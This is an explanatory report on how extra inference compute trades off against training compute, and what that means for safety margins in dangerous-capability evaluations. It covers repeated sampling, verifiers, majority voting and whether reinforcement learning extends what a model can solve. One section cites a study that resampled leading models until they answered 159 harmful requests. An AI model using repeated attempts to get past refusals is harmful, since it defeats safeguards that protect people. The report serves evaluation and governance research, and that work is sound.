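# Where extra inference compute stops substituting for training compute

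## Training compute, inference compute and the safety margin

Training compute is the arithmetic used to train an AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text or solves problems well. Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the arithmetic used for inference, which means running the finished model on a task. Both are measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is one addition or one multiplication.

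For years, training compute was the main measure for predicting what a model could do, and regulators wrote it into law. It became less adequate in late 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning model" that writes out long working before it answers and does better when it can work for longer. A model's abilities now depend partly on how much its user is willing to spend. This complicates safety testing because someone who misuses a model may have a very different budget from its testers.

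### Counting the operations

The standard estimate of training compute is 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments a model processes. As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass takes about 2N operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) makes the usual assumption that the backward pass takes twice as many operations, or 4N, which brings the total to 6N per token. A finished model needs only the forward pass, so running it on D tokens takes about 2ND operations.

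Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. If the model then reads a question and writes an answer, 10,000 tokens in all, that takes 2 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁴ = 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The training run therefore uses as much compute as 300 million such answers. Real models show a similar gap. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), an Epoch AI study, gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and 3 × 10¹¹ for one forward pass.

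These are rough figures. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) puts the constant between 5 and 8 in practice. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, N should count only the active ones. The 2ND estimate also leaves out the per-token work that grows with the length of the text, so it undercounts very long runs. Training itself now includes a good deal of inference. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the developer strengthens whatever led to good results. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate each practice token, another to check it against a reference copy of the model, and the usual 6N to learn from it, for a total of about 10N per token.

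None of this matters much when people compare compute in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. In the example, generating a thousand answers to one question takes 3 OOMs more compute than generating one, but still only about 1/300,000 of the compute used in the training run. Training a bigger model would take far more.

### Three ways to spend more on one task

The crudest way to use extra inference compute is to let the model try the same problem again. Each attempt starts from scratch, and the attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Someone with enough hardware can run all of them at once, so a thousand attempts can finish in the same time as one. Researchers call this parallel scaling.

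A user can also steer the search with a verifier, which judges attempts. It can be a unit test for a program, a proof checker, a second model that scores answers, or a person. If the verifier judges only finished answers, it just picks the best one, a method called best-of-N. It can also guide the search along the way if it scores unfinished work. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a verifier to estimate, after each step of a mathematical solution, how likely it was to lead to a correct answer. A search can then generate several candidate next steps and use its remaining computation to continue from the promising ones. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero do something similar when they look ahead through a tree of moves.

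The third option, called serial scaling, is to let a single attempt run longer. A reasoning model can write out more of its working, notice an error and go back. An agent, a model that uses tools such as a command line in a loop, can run a program, read the error message and try a fix. The limit is usually the token budget, the most tokens the model may read and write on one task. Long runs also exceed the amount of text a model can process at once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had the model replace earlier parts of the run with its own summary to get around this. Their main experiments allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per run, between ten and a thousand times the usual defaults.

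In practice, people mix all of these. A user might start ten long agent runs and use a unit test to choose which one to keep.

### Measuring success, and measuring where it stops

The basic measure is pass@1, the chance that a single ordinary attempt is correct. On a given problem, pass@1 is the model's base competence. Snell and colleagues used it to define difficulty. They drew 2,048 answers to each question, calculated the share that were correct, and sorted the questions into five levels by that share. Difficulty defined this way depends on the model, and it predicted the value of extra inference better than the difficulty labels people had given the same questions.

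With more than one attempt, the measure becomes pass@k, or coverage, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Coverage cannot fall as k grows. Relying on it also assumes that somebody can recognise the correct attempt, which is a much safer assumption for a program with good tests than for an essay.

To compare inference with training, researchers ask how much more training would have produced the same improvement. The exchange rate is the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training compute that one extra OOM of inference compute replaces at equal performance. At a rate of 0.5, a hundred times more inference compute replaces ten times more training compute. The span is the largest amount of training compute that a given inference method can replace. A method might have a good exchange rate but a short span, so that the first tenfold increase in inference compute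 replaces a lot of training compute and the fourth replaces almost none. Villalobos and Atkinson expected spans of one or two OOMs in most cases, with much longer ones possible where answers are easy to check.

The terms "plateau" and "ceiling" are also easy to confuse. A plateau is a flattening observed within the budgets tested. McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at the full budget with the score at half of it, and counted a curve as flat if it was gaining less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. A ceiling is a level that a given model, using a given method, would not pass at any affordable budget. It can't be observed directly, only inferred from plateaus, and a plateau can have other causes, such as a time limit, a cap on the number of steps, or poor management of a long run.

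A model's measured capability can depend heavily on its token budget. AISI runs a simulated network attack named The Last Ones, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested could complete the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded no completions and might have concluded that the models couldn't complete the attack at any budget.

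### The evaluator's problem

A dangerous-capability evaluation tries to find out whether a model could give real help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The evaluator picks tasks, sets a budget, runs the model and compares the result with a threshold for concern. The result holds only for that budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports on cyber tests AISI ran with the security firm Irregular, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens but might reach 30% at 50 million, which could put it over a risk threshold.

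Test records sometimes show that the token budget constrained a model. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) looked at two unnamed models on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. One hit the token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts. The other did so in 19%, and more often gave up long before the limit. The first model might still have failed with more tokens, but its failures are much weaker evidence of inability than the second model's.

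Safety testers may spend far less on inference than some users would. In *RL for LLMs* (2026), a lecture at Stanford, Noam Brown of OpenAI put the typical safety evaluation at under $100 of inference and said that a determined state could easily spend $10 million. These are round numbers from a slide, not measurements. Taken at face value, they are five orders of magnitude apart, and even a gap of three would make it hard to judge from the test what such a user could do with the model.

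Evaluators can respond by spending more, up to a point. At its limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average. But an attacker needs only one success on one target, while an evaluator needs many tasks and several runs of each. The AISI suite that McFadyen and colleagues used has 71 cyber tasks, with five runs per task, so at $10 a run it costs about $3,500 per model. Spending a thousand times more per run would raise that to $3.5 million for one model on one suite. Evaluators are also short of time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers now get far less time with a model before its release, just as compute costs strain their budgets. More money can't shorten some tests, because, as Brown pointed out, the only sure way to learn what a system does after a month of work is to run it for a month.

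The evaluator measures what it can afford to measure, then keeps a safety margin between measured capability and the danger threshold to allow for what the test missed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to match their testing methods to the capabilities of potential misusers, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists adapting test-time compute among the code's examples. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the code also requires developers to quantify their safety margin with regard to gaps and limitations in their evaluations. To comply, an evaluator still has to estimate numerically how much capability a thousandfold increase in inference compute would have added.

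### If every tenfold increase bought the same gain

The simplest way to get a number is to assume that the gains continue at a constant rate, and some evidence supports this. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites OpenAI's own results for o1, whose accuracy on a mathematics competition rose linearly with the logarithm of test-time compute. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points on its cyber tasks.

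In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord turned the idea into a rule of thumb that each order of magnitude of extra inference compute improves a model as much as 0.7 orders of magnitude of extra training compute. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP gets 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like a model trained with about 10²⁷ FLOP. Its training compute is below the EU AI Act's regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but it performs like a model trained with about 100 times that amount.

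On this assumption the margin follows from one line of arithmetic:

margin (in OOMs of training compute) = exchange rate × log₁₀(user's budget ÷ evaluator's budget)

At a rate of 0.7 OOMs of training per OOM of inference, a user who uses a thousand times more inference compute than the evaluator gains the equivalent of 2.1 OOMs of training. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that successive GPT models, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, differ by about 2 OOMs. The evaluator would therefore have to treat the model being tested as if it were from the next generation. With Brown's figures, the margin is 3.5 OOMs, which is closer to two generations.

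The rule becomes hard to believe when extrapolated further. The small model from the worked example, trained with 6 × 10²² FLOP, would need about a million times more inference compute to match a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Generating a million of its 10,000-token answers takes 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 1/300 of its training compute. If the rule held for every problem, anyone with a hard enough question could run a small model for longer instead of using a frontier model.

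Scores pose a different problem because they can't exceed 100%. AISI's illustrative jump from 5% to 30% is a gain of about 18 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. At that rate, three more tenfold increases would raise the score to 84%, and a fourth would take it past 100%. Gains would have to slow before then, but this slowdown would come from the cap on scores, so an evaluator couldn't use it to infer the model's limits on harder tasks.

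Ord thought the rule had limits. He noted that many techniques of the time reached plateaus that no amount of extra inference could overcome, but added that AI companies were quickly finding ways to use larger multiples. In his February 2025 paper, he wrote of inference scaling derailing governance by training-compute thresholds. His October revision, GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, says only that it could "potentially undermine" such measures.

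The evidence since then is mixed. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), Ruiloba Portilla plotted benchmark scores against tokens used and found that the curve for the best models flattened in every release period he looked at. He concluded that a given amount of training compute probably limits how much inference can add. His curves average whichever models scored highest in each band of token use, though, so they can't show the limit for any single model. Snell and colleagues did follow a single model, and found very little benefit from extra inference on the hardest questions. But in the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, all ten models that attempted AISI's suite of cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

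An evaluator who assumes constant gains from inference compute where a ceiling exists will set the safety margin too wide and may hold back a model that poses no danger. If the evaluator instead mistakes a plateau caused by the test for a real ceiling, the margin will be too narrow, and a well-funded attacker may be the first to discover that more compute still helps. Which mistake is more likely depends on which problems and ways of using compute break the constant-gain assumption, and after how many tenfold increases in compute.

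## Repeated attempts and problems the model almost never solves

Making independent attempts at a problem is the simplest way to use inference compute, and the easiest to analyse. How much the extra attempts help depends on p, the model's chance of solving the problem in a single attempt. A handful of attempts is usually enough when p is 0.3, but no realistic number is enough when p is one in a billion. Benchmarks mix both kinds of problem, so as attempts increase, the average score can rise steadily, plateau, or do one after the other.

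### From one problem to a whole benchmark

An attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When k is much smaller than 1/p, the chance of success is close to kp, so ten times more attempts make success about ten times as likely. For small p, the chance reaches about 63% at k = 1/p and 99% at k = 5/p, after which more attempts add almost nothing.

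Coverage on a benchmark is the average pass@k over its problems, each with its own p. Suppose a model has p = 0.3 on 40% of the problems, p = 0.001 on another 40%, and p = 10⁻⁹ on the remaining 20%. The middle columns below give the chance of at least one success on a problem from each group.

| Attempts per problem | p = 0.3 | p = 0.001 | p = 10⁻⁹ | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.1% | about 0 | 12% |
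| 10 | 97% | 1% | about 0 | 39% |
| 100 | about 100% | 9.5% | about 0 | 44% |
| 1,000 | about 100% | 63% | 0.0001% | 65% |
| 10,000 | about 100% | about 100% | 0.001% | 80% |
| 1,000,000 | about 100% | about 100% | 0.1% | 80% |

Coverage rises by only about 5 percentage points between 10 and 100 attempts, then by another 36 points between 100 and 10,000. It then levels off at 80%, and going from 10,000 attempts to a million adds 0.02 points. Someone who stopped at 100 attempts might have wrongly concluded that the model was near its limit.

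In practice, repeated attempts can solve no more than 80% of the problems. A billion attempts at each of the remaining problems would solve about 63% of them, but that would take too much compute. The 10-billion-parameter model from the earlier worked example uses 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per answer, so a billion attempts at one problem would take 2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than three times the compute used to train the model.

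Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that putting the mean value of p into the formula, instead of averaging over problems, overestimates coverage. Here the mean is 0.12, which would predict coverage above 99.99% after 100 attempts, but the true figure is 44%. Nearly all the success behind that mean comes from the easy problems, where coverage soon can't rise any further.

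### When attempts aren't independent

The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance p of success, whatever happened in the others. This is nearly true when the prompt is fixed and each attempt uses fresh random choices. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured almost no dependence between attempts at the same problem. Attempts can also be independent without being varied. A model that makes the same mistake 999 times in 1,000 still fits the formula, with p = 0.001.

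The assumption fails when attempts share something. If they all branch from the same half-written solution, they inherit its errors, and a hundred of them help less than a hundred fresh starts would. Agents attacking the same live network can interfere with each other, for instance if one agent's failed logins lock the account. Sharing can also help, since someone who reads the error messages from one attempt before starting the next may do much better than the formula predicts.

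Changing the prompt, the tools or the token budget also changes p, so a ceiling found with one setup may disappear with another, even though the model is the same.

### Ten thousand attempts per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama 3 models 10,000 attempts at each problem in four tasks: two sets of mathematical word problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH), formal proofs, and programming contests. (This is Bradley Brown, not OpenAI's Noam Brown.) On a fifth task, fixing real software bugs from SWE-bench Lite, they gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 attempts per bug.

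Coverage rose on all five. DeepSeek's model went from fixing 15.9% of bugs to fixing 56%, above the best single-attempt result at the time, 43%. On MATH, the smaller Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, solved 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts and 98.4% with 10,000, which left two of the 128 unsolved. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, improved more than 300-fold on the programming contests, from 0.02% to 7.1%, but still left 93% of the problems unsolved after 10,000 attempts each.

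The eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, didn't solve a single programming contest problem in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspected that the models' training data contained too little code. Yet the Pythia model with 160 million parameters solved 57% of MATH problems with 10,000 attempts, up from 0.27% with one. Some of those successes are probably lucky guesses, because the check compares only the final answer, and a model that guesses a short number thousands of times will sometimes get it right. A program that passes a set of tests is much harder to produce by chance.

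A problem can also go unsolved because the test is wrong. The only GSM8K problem that Llama 3 70B failed in all 10,000 attempts had an incorrect answer key.

The way researchers estimate coverage puts a further limit on what these curves can show. Brown and colleagues generated N answers to each problem, counted the C correct ones, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the N are all wrong. If C is zero, the formula gives zero at every k up to N, whether the true p is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁵⁰. The two problems therefore get the same estimate after 10,000 failed attempts, though a million attempts would almost certainly solve the one with p = 10⁻⁵.

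### Why the curves look smooth

Llama 3 and Gemma are long out of date, so their scores matter less now than the shape of their curves. Their coverage rose almost in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of attempts, over several orders of magnitude. But the chance of solving a single problem climbs from about 10% to 99% with less than a hundredfold increase in attempts, then levels off.

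Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how exponential improvement on each problem produces a power law across a whole set. They used the Pythia results on 128 MATH problems and results from repeated attempts to get leading models to answer 159 harmful requests. On each problem or request, the chance that every attempt would fail fell exponentially with the number of attempts, k, as the formula predicts. For most models, the shortfall averaged over the whole set followed a power law, shrinking far more slowly, in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant b.

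The explanation is the number of problems with p close to zero. With k attempts, a model solves most problems whose p is well above 1/k and few whose p is well below it, so the unsolved share is roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. If the density of problems near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), integrating from 0 to 1/k gives a share proportional to k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues prove the exact version of this result. They also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in coverage can arise only if the density has this form near zero.

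With b = 0.3, each tenfold increase in attempts halves the unsolved share. A model that leaves 40% of problems unsolved at 100 attempts would leave 20% at 1,000 and 10% at 10,000. Llama 3 8B was the exception in the attack data. Attackers succeeded on every request within their budget, so there was no tail of nearly impossible requests, and the shortfall shrank faster than any power law.

When the extra compute goes into independent attempts, the constant-gain rule assumes that every factor-of-ten range of p holds the same share of problems. A tenfold increase in attempts raises the score by roughly the share of problems whose p falls in the next such range. The three-group example has wide empty ranges, and its curve goes flat wherever k crosses one of them. The problems may not be spread evenly for a given language model, and an even spread seen between 0.1 and 0.0001 may not continue down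 to 10⁻⁷.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the rest of the curve by estimating the distribution of p from a modest number of attempts. On artificial data with a known answer, their method matched the accuracy of ordinary curve-fitting with two to four orders of magnitude less inference compute. That saving could help an evaluator who has less compute than the attacker. But the forecast depends on the assumed shape of the distribution below the smallest p that the attempts could detect. In the three-group example, 10,000 attempts per problem would leave a fifth of the problems unsolved. The evaluator couldn't tell from those attempts whether p for the unsolved problems is 10⁻⁹ or just below 10⁻⁵, in which case 100 times as many attempts would solve most of them.

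### What a better success rate per step is worth

Training can change p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, while repeated sampling leaves it unchanged. On problems with many steps, a moderate improvement in the success rate of each step raises p by a large factor.

Suppose a solution has 30 steps, all of which must be right, and a model gets each step right half the time, independently of the others. The whole solution is then correct with probability 0.5³⁰, about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. If training raises the rate to 80% per step, the probability becomes 0.8³⁰, about 1.2 × 10⁻³, which is 1.3 million times higher. For an even chance of at least one correct solution, the weaker model needs about 740 million attempts and the stronger one about 560.

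Raising the success rate on each step from 50% to 80% is equivalent to increasing the number of attempts by log₁₀(0.8/0.5), or about 0.2, orders of magnitude per step, which comes to 6.1 over thirty steps. The same training would be equivalent to only a tenfold increase in attempts on a five-step problem, but to twelve orders of magnitude on a sixty-step problem. In the three-group example, it would move the fifth of problems that the model almost never solves into the difficult group, and coverage at 10,000 attempts would rise from 80% to nearly 100%.

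In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) invented four kinds of symbolic puzzle, including one based on moves of a Rubik's cube and one on arithmetic in a cipher. They used reinforcement learning to train small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on problems that chain two to five operations. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, it solved 22.6% at least one time in eight afterwards, and its average success rate on those was about 60%. In most of the models, success on the whole problem correlated closely with the product of the success rates on the separate steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

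Wang and colleagues treat 128 failures as a sign that the model lacks the capability, but that conclusion is too strong. In their own illustration, a problem has five steps, each with a 30% chance of success, so the chance of solving it in one attempt is p = 0.0024. The chance of at least one success in 128 attempts is then about 27%. The model could probably have solved some of the "impossible" problems in a thousand attempts. Still, the average success rate of 60% after training is far higher than extra attempts at the old p would have achieved for the same money.

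The 30-step calculation also assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, and real solutions can depart from this in either direction. If all the steps depend on one skill, they tend to succeed or fail together. A model that applies the skill correctly on half of its attempts will solve the problem half the time, not once in a billion attempts. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes will also succeed more often than the product of the per-step success rates. But a problem may have 29 routine steps and one that needs an idea the model almost never has. Training that makes only the routine steps more reliable will then barely raise the success rate. The factor of a million also leaves out the compute used for the training, which could be large.

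### Does reinforcement learning extend what a model can reach?

A typical reinforcement learning (RL) run makes 8 or 16 attempts at each problem, so at p = 10⁻⁹ it will almost never produce a correct answer to strengthen. RL can therefore reach such problems only indirectly, by improving the model on easier ones, as in the puzzle experiment. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether this happens in practice.

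Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems with images. Most were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models solved more problems, sometimes by nearly 30%. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then moved ahead. On the Minerva mathematics set, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

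Lucky guesses don't seem to explain it. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models could solve. The base model solved 25 of these, 24 of them with at least one valid line of reasoning. They concluded that RL as then practised makes a model find its existing solutions more often, without adding new ones. Distillation, which trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger one, did raise coverage at every number of attempts, which fits the idea that new abilities had to come from outside the model.

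Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer an explanation for the fall in coverage that doesn't assume RL teaches the model nothing. If a model solves a problem once in eight training attempts, its chance of success on each attempt, p, is probably around 1/8, and its chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts is practically 100%. More training on that problem can't improve coverage, but it can concentrate the model on a few lines of reasoning and drive out rarer ones needed for other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data in their run, single-attempt success rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage at 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

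Although the average fell, Chen and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable after training, while a larger number that it had solved no longer were. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, coverage at 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. So the decline that Yue and colleagues measured is at least partly due to which problems the training focuses on. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary (2026)* adds that the lost problems are those where repeated attempts had helped most, though its evidence comes from one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

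The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues is ProRL, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and others, which argues that RL needs to run for longer. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) describes ProRL as claiming that a model trained with prolonged RL can solve some problems that the base model can't, even with extensive sampling. ProRL's method also trains on a wide range of tasks and periodically resets the reference model that limits how far training can drift.

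Results from shorter or more ordinary RL mostly support Yue and colleagues. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The researchers cancelled a planned longer run because of this result, so the paper doesn't test ProRL's claim. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model had solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but its average success rate on them was already 23.5% per attempt, so they were never hard to solve with repeated attempts.

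The strongest evidence on the other side comes from work where researchers could inspect every step. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a model from scratch to simplify strings of symbols by known rules, then applied RL that rewarded only the right final answer. On the two hardest levels, with 16 problems each, the base model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem. After RL, the model solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts that merge several rule applications into one. They found a similar effect when Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, simplified logic circuits. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts at four levels of difficulty, while the version before RL rarely solved any in 1,024.

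The harder levels were hard by design because the step-by-step solution didn't fit within a 256-token limit. With a higher limit, the starting model might have solved many of them step by step. So the experiment shows RL getting past a ceiling on repeated attempts at a fixed length, but it leaves open whether longer attempts would also have gotten past it.

Tests on agents are less conclusive than they first appear. *KARL* (2026) reports that two attempts by an RL-trained search agent beat sixteen by its base model. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model can't catch up, since the base models in Yue and colleagues' tests often needed tens or hundreds. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested up to 64 attempts by an agent that answers questions by searching a set of documents. On 100 questions where the second search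 depends on what the first one found, the RL-trained agent solved five that the base model didn't and missed one that the base model solved. They call this a substantial expansion, specific to tasks that chain searches together. But RL also gained five and lost one on 100 questions with two unrelated searches, and it gained three and lost three on a mathematics control, which the training didn't cover. The ten gains and two losses across both sets of search questions suggest some real improvement, but they give little support to the claim that it is specific to chained searches.

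Part of the disagreement is about words. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so in a technical sense any correct solution is already "in" the base model. Raising p from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³ only makes an existing solution more likely, but it lets a user find in an afternoon a solution they would otherwise never see. This comparison depends on whether RL raises p by more than a user could make up for with extra attempts. Standard RL on mathematics mostly hasn't within the budgets tested, but RL that builds long solutions out of practised steps sometimes has, by a factor of 64 or more in attempts. Most of these experiments used models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they're weak evidence about the far larger RL runs behind frontier models.

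An evaluator therefore can't treat a base model's coverage, even at a thousand attempts, as an upper bound on what the model could do after more RL. The evaluator also can't safely assume that the RL-trained version still solves everything the base model could. If a developer releases both versions, the evaluator has to test both, because a well-funded user can sample from either one.

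## Choosing the correct answer among many attempts

Measuring coverage on a benchmark requires an answer key to identify the correct attempt, but someone with a new problem has no answer key. If a model gives 1,000 answers and only one is right, picking one at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, no better than making a single attempt. The extra attempts help only if the user can choose better than at random.

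### Voting for the most common answer

The method that uses the least compute is majority voting, which picks the most common answer even if it has far less than half the votes. It needs no verifier, but it only works for answers that are easy to compare, such as numbers.

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 20% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 5% of the time. A vote among a few hundred attempts will almost certainly select the correct answer. But if one wrong answer comes up 30% of the time, that answer wins the vote, and more attempts make this more certain. A vote among 1,000 attempts would then almost never select the correct answer, even though a single attempt would be right 20% of the time.

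With enough attempts, the benchmark score under voting approaches the share of problems for which the model's most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this share the modal ceiling, after the mode, or most common value. More attempts can't raise the ceiling, but training can, because it changes how often the model gives each answer. If training raised the correct answer from 20% to 35% in the example, and the mistake stayed at 30%, a large enough vote would go from almost always wrong to almost always right.

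Bay and Yearick measured the gap between coverage and voting using a public set of answers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had attempted 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times each. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. At least one of the 256 attempts was right on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only 45%. Voting had already reached that accuracy by about 64 attempts. On 43% of the problems, the model produced the correct answer at least once, but voting selected a wrong one.

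The paper also says that the 256 attempts "reduce to about thirteen". This is the effective number of different answers on a typical problem, not the number of independent attempts. It is calculated as 1/Σpₐ², where pₐ is the share of attempts that gave answer a. The attempts were almost independent, but they repeatedly gave the same few answers, so the result of the vote stopped changing early.

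Voting still raised accuracy from 27% to 45%. The correct answer got more than half the votes on only 20% of the problems, so most of the problems that voting solved were ones the model usually got wrong, but with wrong answers that differed from each other. The gap between voting accuracy and coverage was smaller for stronger models. On the GSM8K word problems, with 10,000 attempts each, voting levelled off at 87% for Llama 3 8B and 97% for the 70B version, while coverage was about 100% for both. Bay and Yearick didn't test whether more varied prompts or sampling settings would raise the ceiling.

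They also describe a limit on measuring a model's average accuracy on a type of problem, which is a separate issue from choosing an answer. Repeating the same few problems adds little information about that average, because attempts at one problem share its difficulty. If ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same problem, n attempts give only as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent observations, which can't exceed 1/ρ. On GSM8K and MATH, ρ was between about 0.4 and 0.6, so 10,000 attempts at one problem gave about as much information as two independent observations. An evaluator can fix this by adding problems, but that wouldn't help a user who has one problem and can't tell which answer is right.

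### The limit set by an imperfect verifier

A strong verifier can pick out a correct answer that is too rare to win a vote, as *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out. But most verifiers sometimes accept wrong answers. As before, p is the chance that an attempt is correct; t is the chance that the verifier accepts a correct attempt, and f is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The user keeps sampling until the verifier accepts an attempt.

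On each attempt, the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability pt and a wrong answer with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise it rejects the attempt and the user tries again under the same conditions. The chance that the accepted answer is correct is therefore the correct share of all acceptances:

P(correct | accepted) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. Take a verifier that accepts every correct answer and only 2% of wrong ones, so t = 1 and f = 0.02. The accepted answer is correct 96% of the time at p = 0.3, 34% at p = 0.01 and 5% at p = 0.001. At p = 0.001, the model needs 1,000 attempts on average to produce a correct answer, but the verifier accepts an answer about once every 48 attempts, so the user usually stops with a wrong answer long before the model produces a correct one.

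Collecting several accepted answers and choosing one at random doesn't help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses this method and finds the same ceiling. It also proves that false acceptances reduce the success rate after N attempts by at most Nf. With f = 0.02, the loss over five attempts is at most 10 percentage points. The verifier therefore looks nearly perfect in a small test, and an evaluator who extrapolates from that test will miss the ceiling.

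The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Before the check, the odds that an attempt is correct are p/(1 − p), and acceptance multiplies them by t/f, which is 50 here. If p is ten times smaller, f must also be about ten times smaller to keep accepted answers as reliable. The table gives the chance that an accepted answer is correct when t = 1.

| Chance per attempt, p | f = 0.02 | f = 0.002 | f = 0.0002 |
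|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 34% | 83% | 98% |
| 0.001 | 5% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.000001 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

This is a second reason training can succeed where more attempts fail. With the same verifier, training that raises p from 0.001 to 0.3 increases the share of accepted answers that are correct from 5% to 96%, whereas making a million more attempts at p = 0.001 leaves it at 5%.

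A user can sometimes raise the ceiling by making the verifier stricter. Many verifiers score answers, and the user sets the minimum score for acceptance. Raising this threshold lowers both f and t, but the ceiling depends on the ratio t/f. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts f from 0.02 to 0.0002 but also rejects nine in ten correct answers, lowering t from 1 to 0.1. The ratio rises from 50 to 500. At p = 0.001, an accepted answer is now correct 33% of the time instead of 5%, and the average number of attempts needed to get one rises from 48 to about 3,300. Extra inference compute improves reliability here because it makes up for the correct answers that the stricter verifier rejects. This works as long as the ratio keeps rising with the threshold. It stops working when some wrong answers pass at any threshold, such as a program with a bug that none of the tests cover.

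*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* notes that repeated verdicts on the same candidate aren't independent, so a second check catches fewer errors than it would if they were. Two independent checks that each accept 2% of wrong answers would both accept only 0.04%, but a fixed set of unit tests will normally give the same verdict every time. New tests, or a different type of verifier, are more likely to catch what the first check missed.

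### Programs that pass the tests and are still wrong

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (earlier titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*). They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, and treated the original unit tests as the verifier. They then ran the programs that passed on much larger sets of hidden tests. One program that passed the original tests was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also truncated decimals to whole numbers. It passed because those tests contained only whole numbers.

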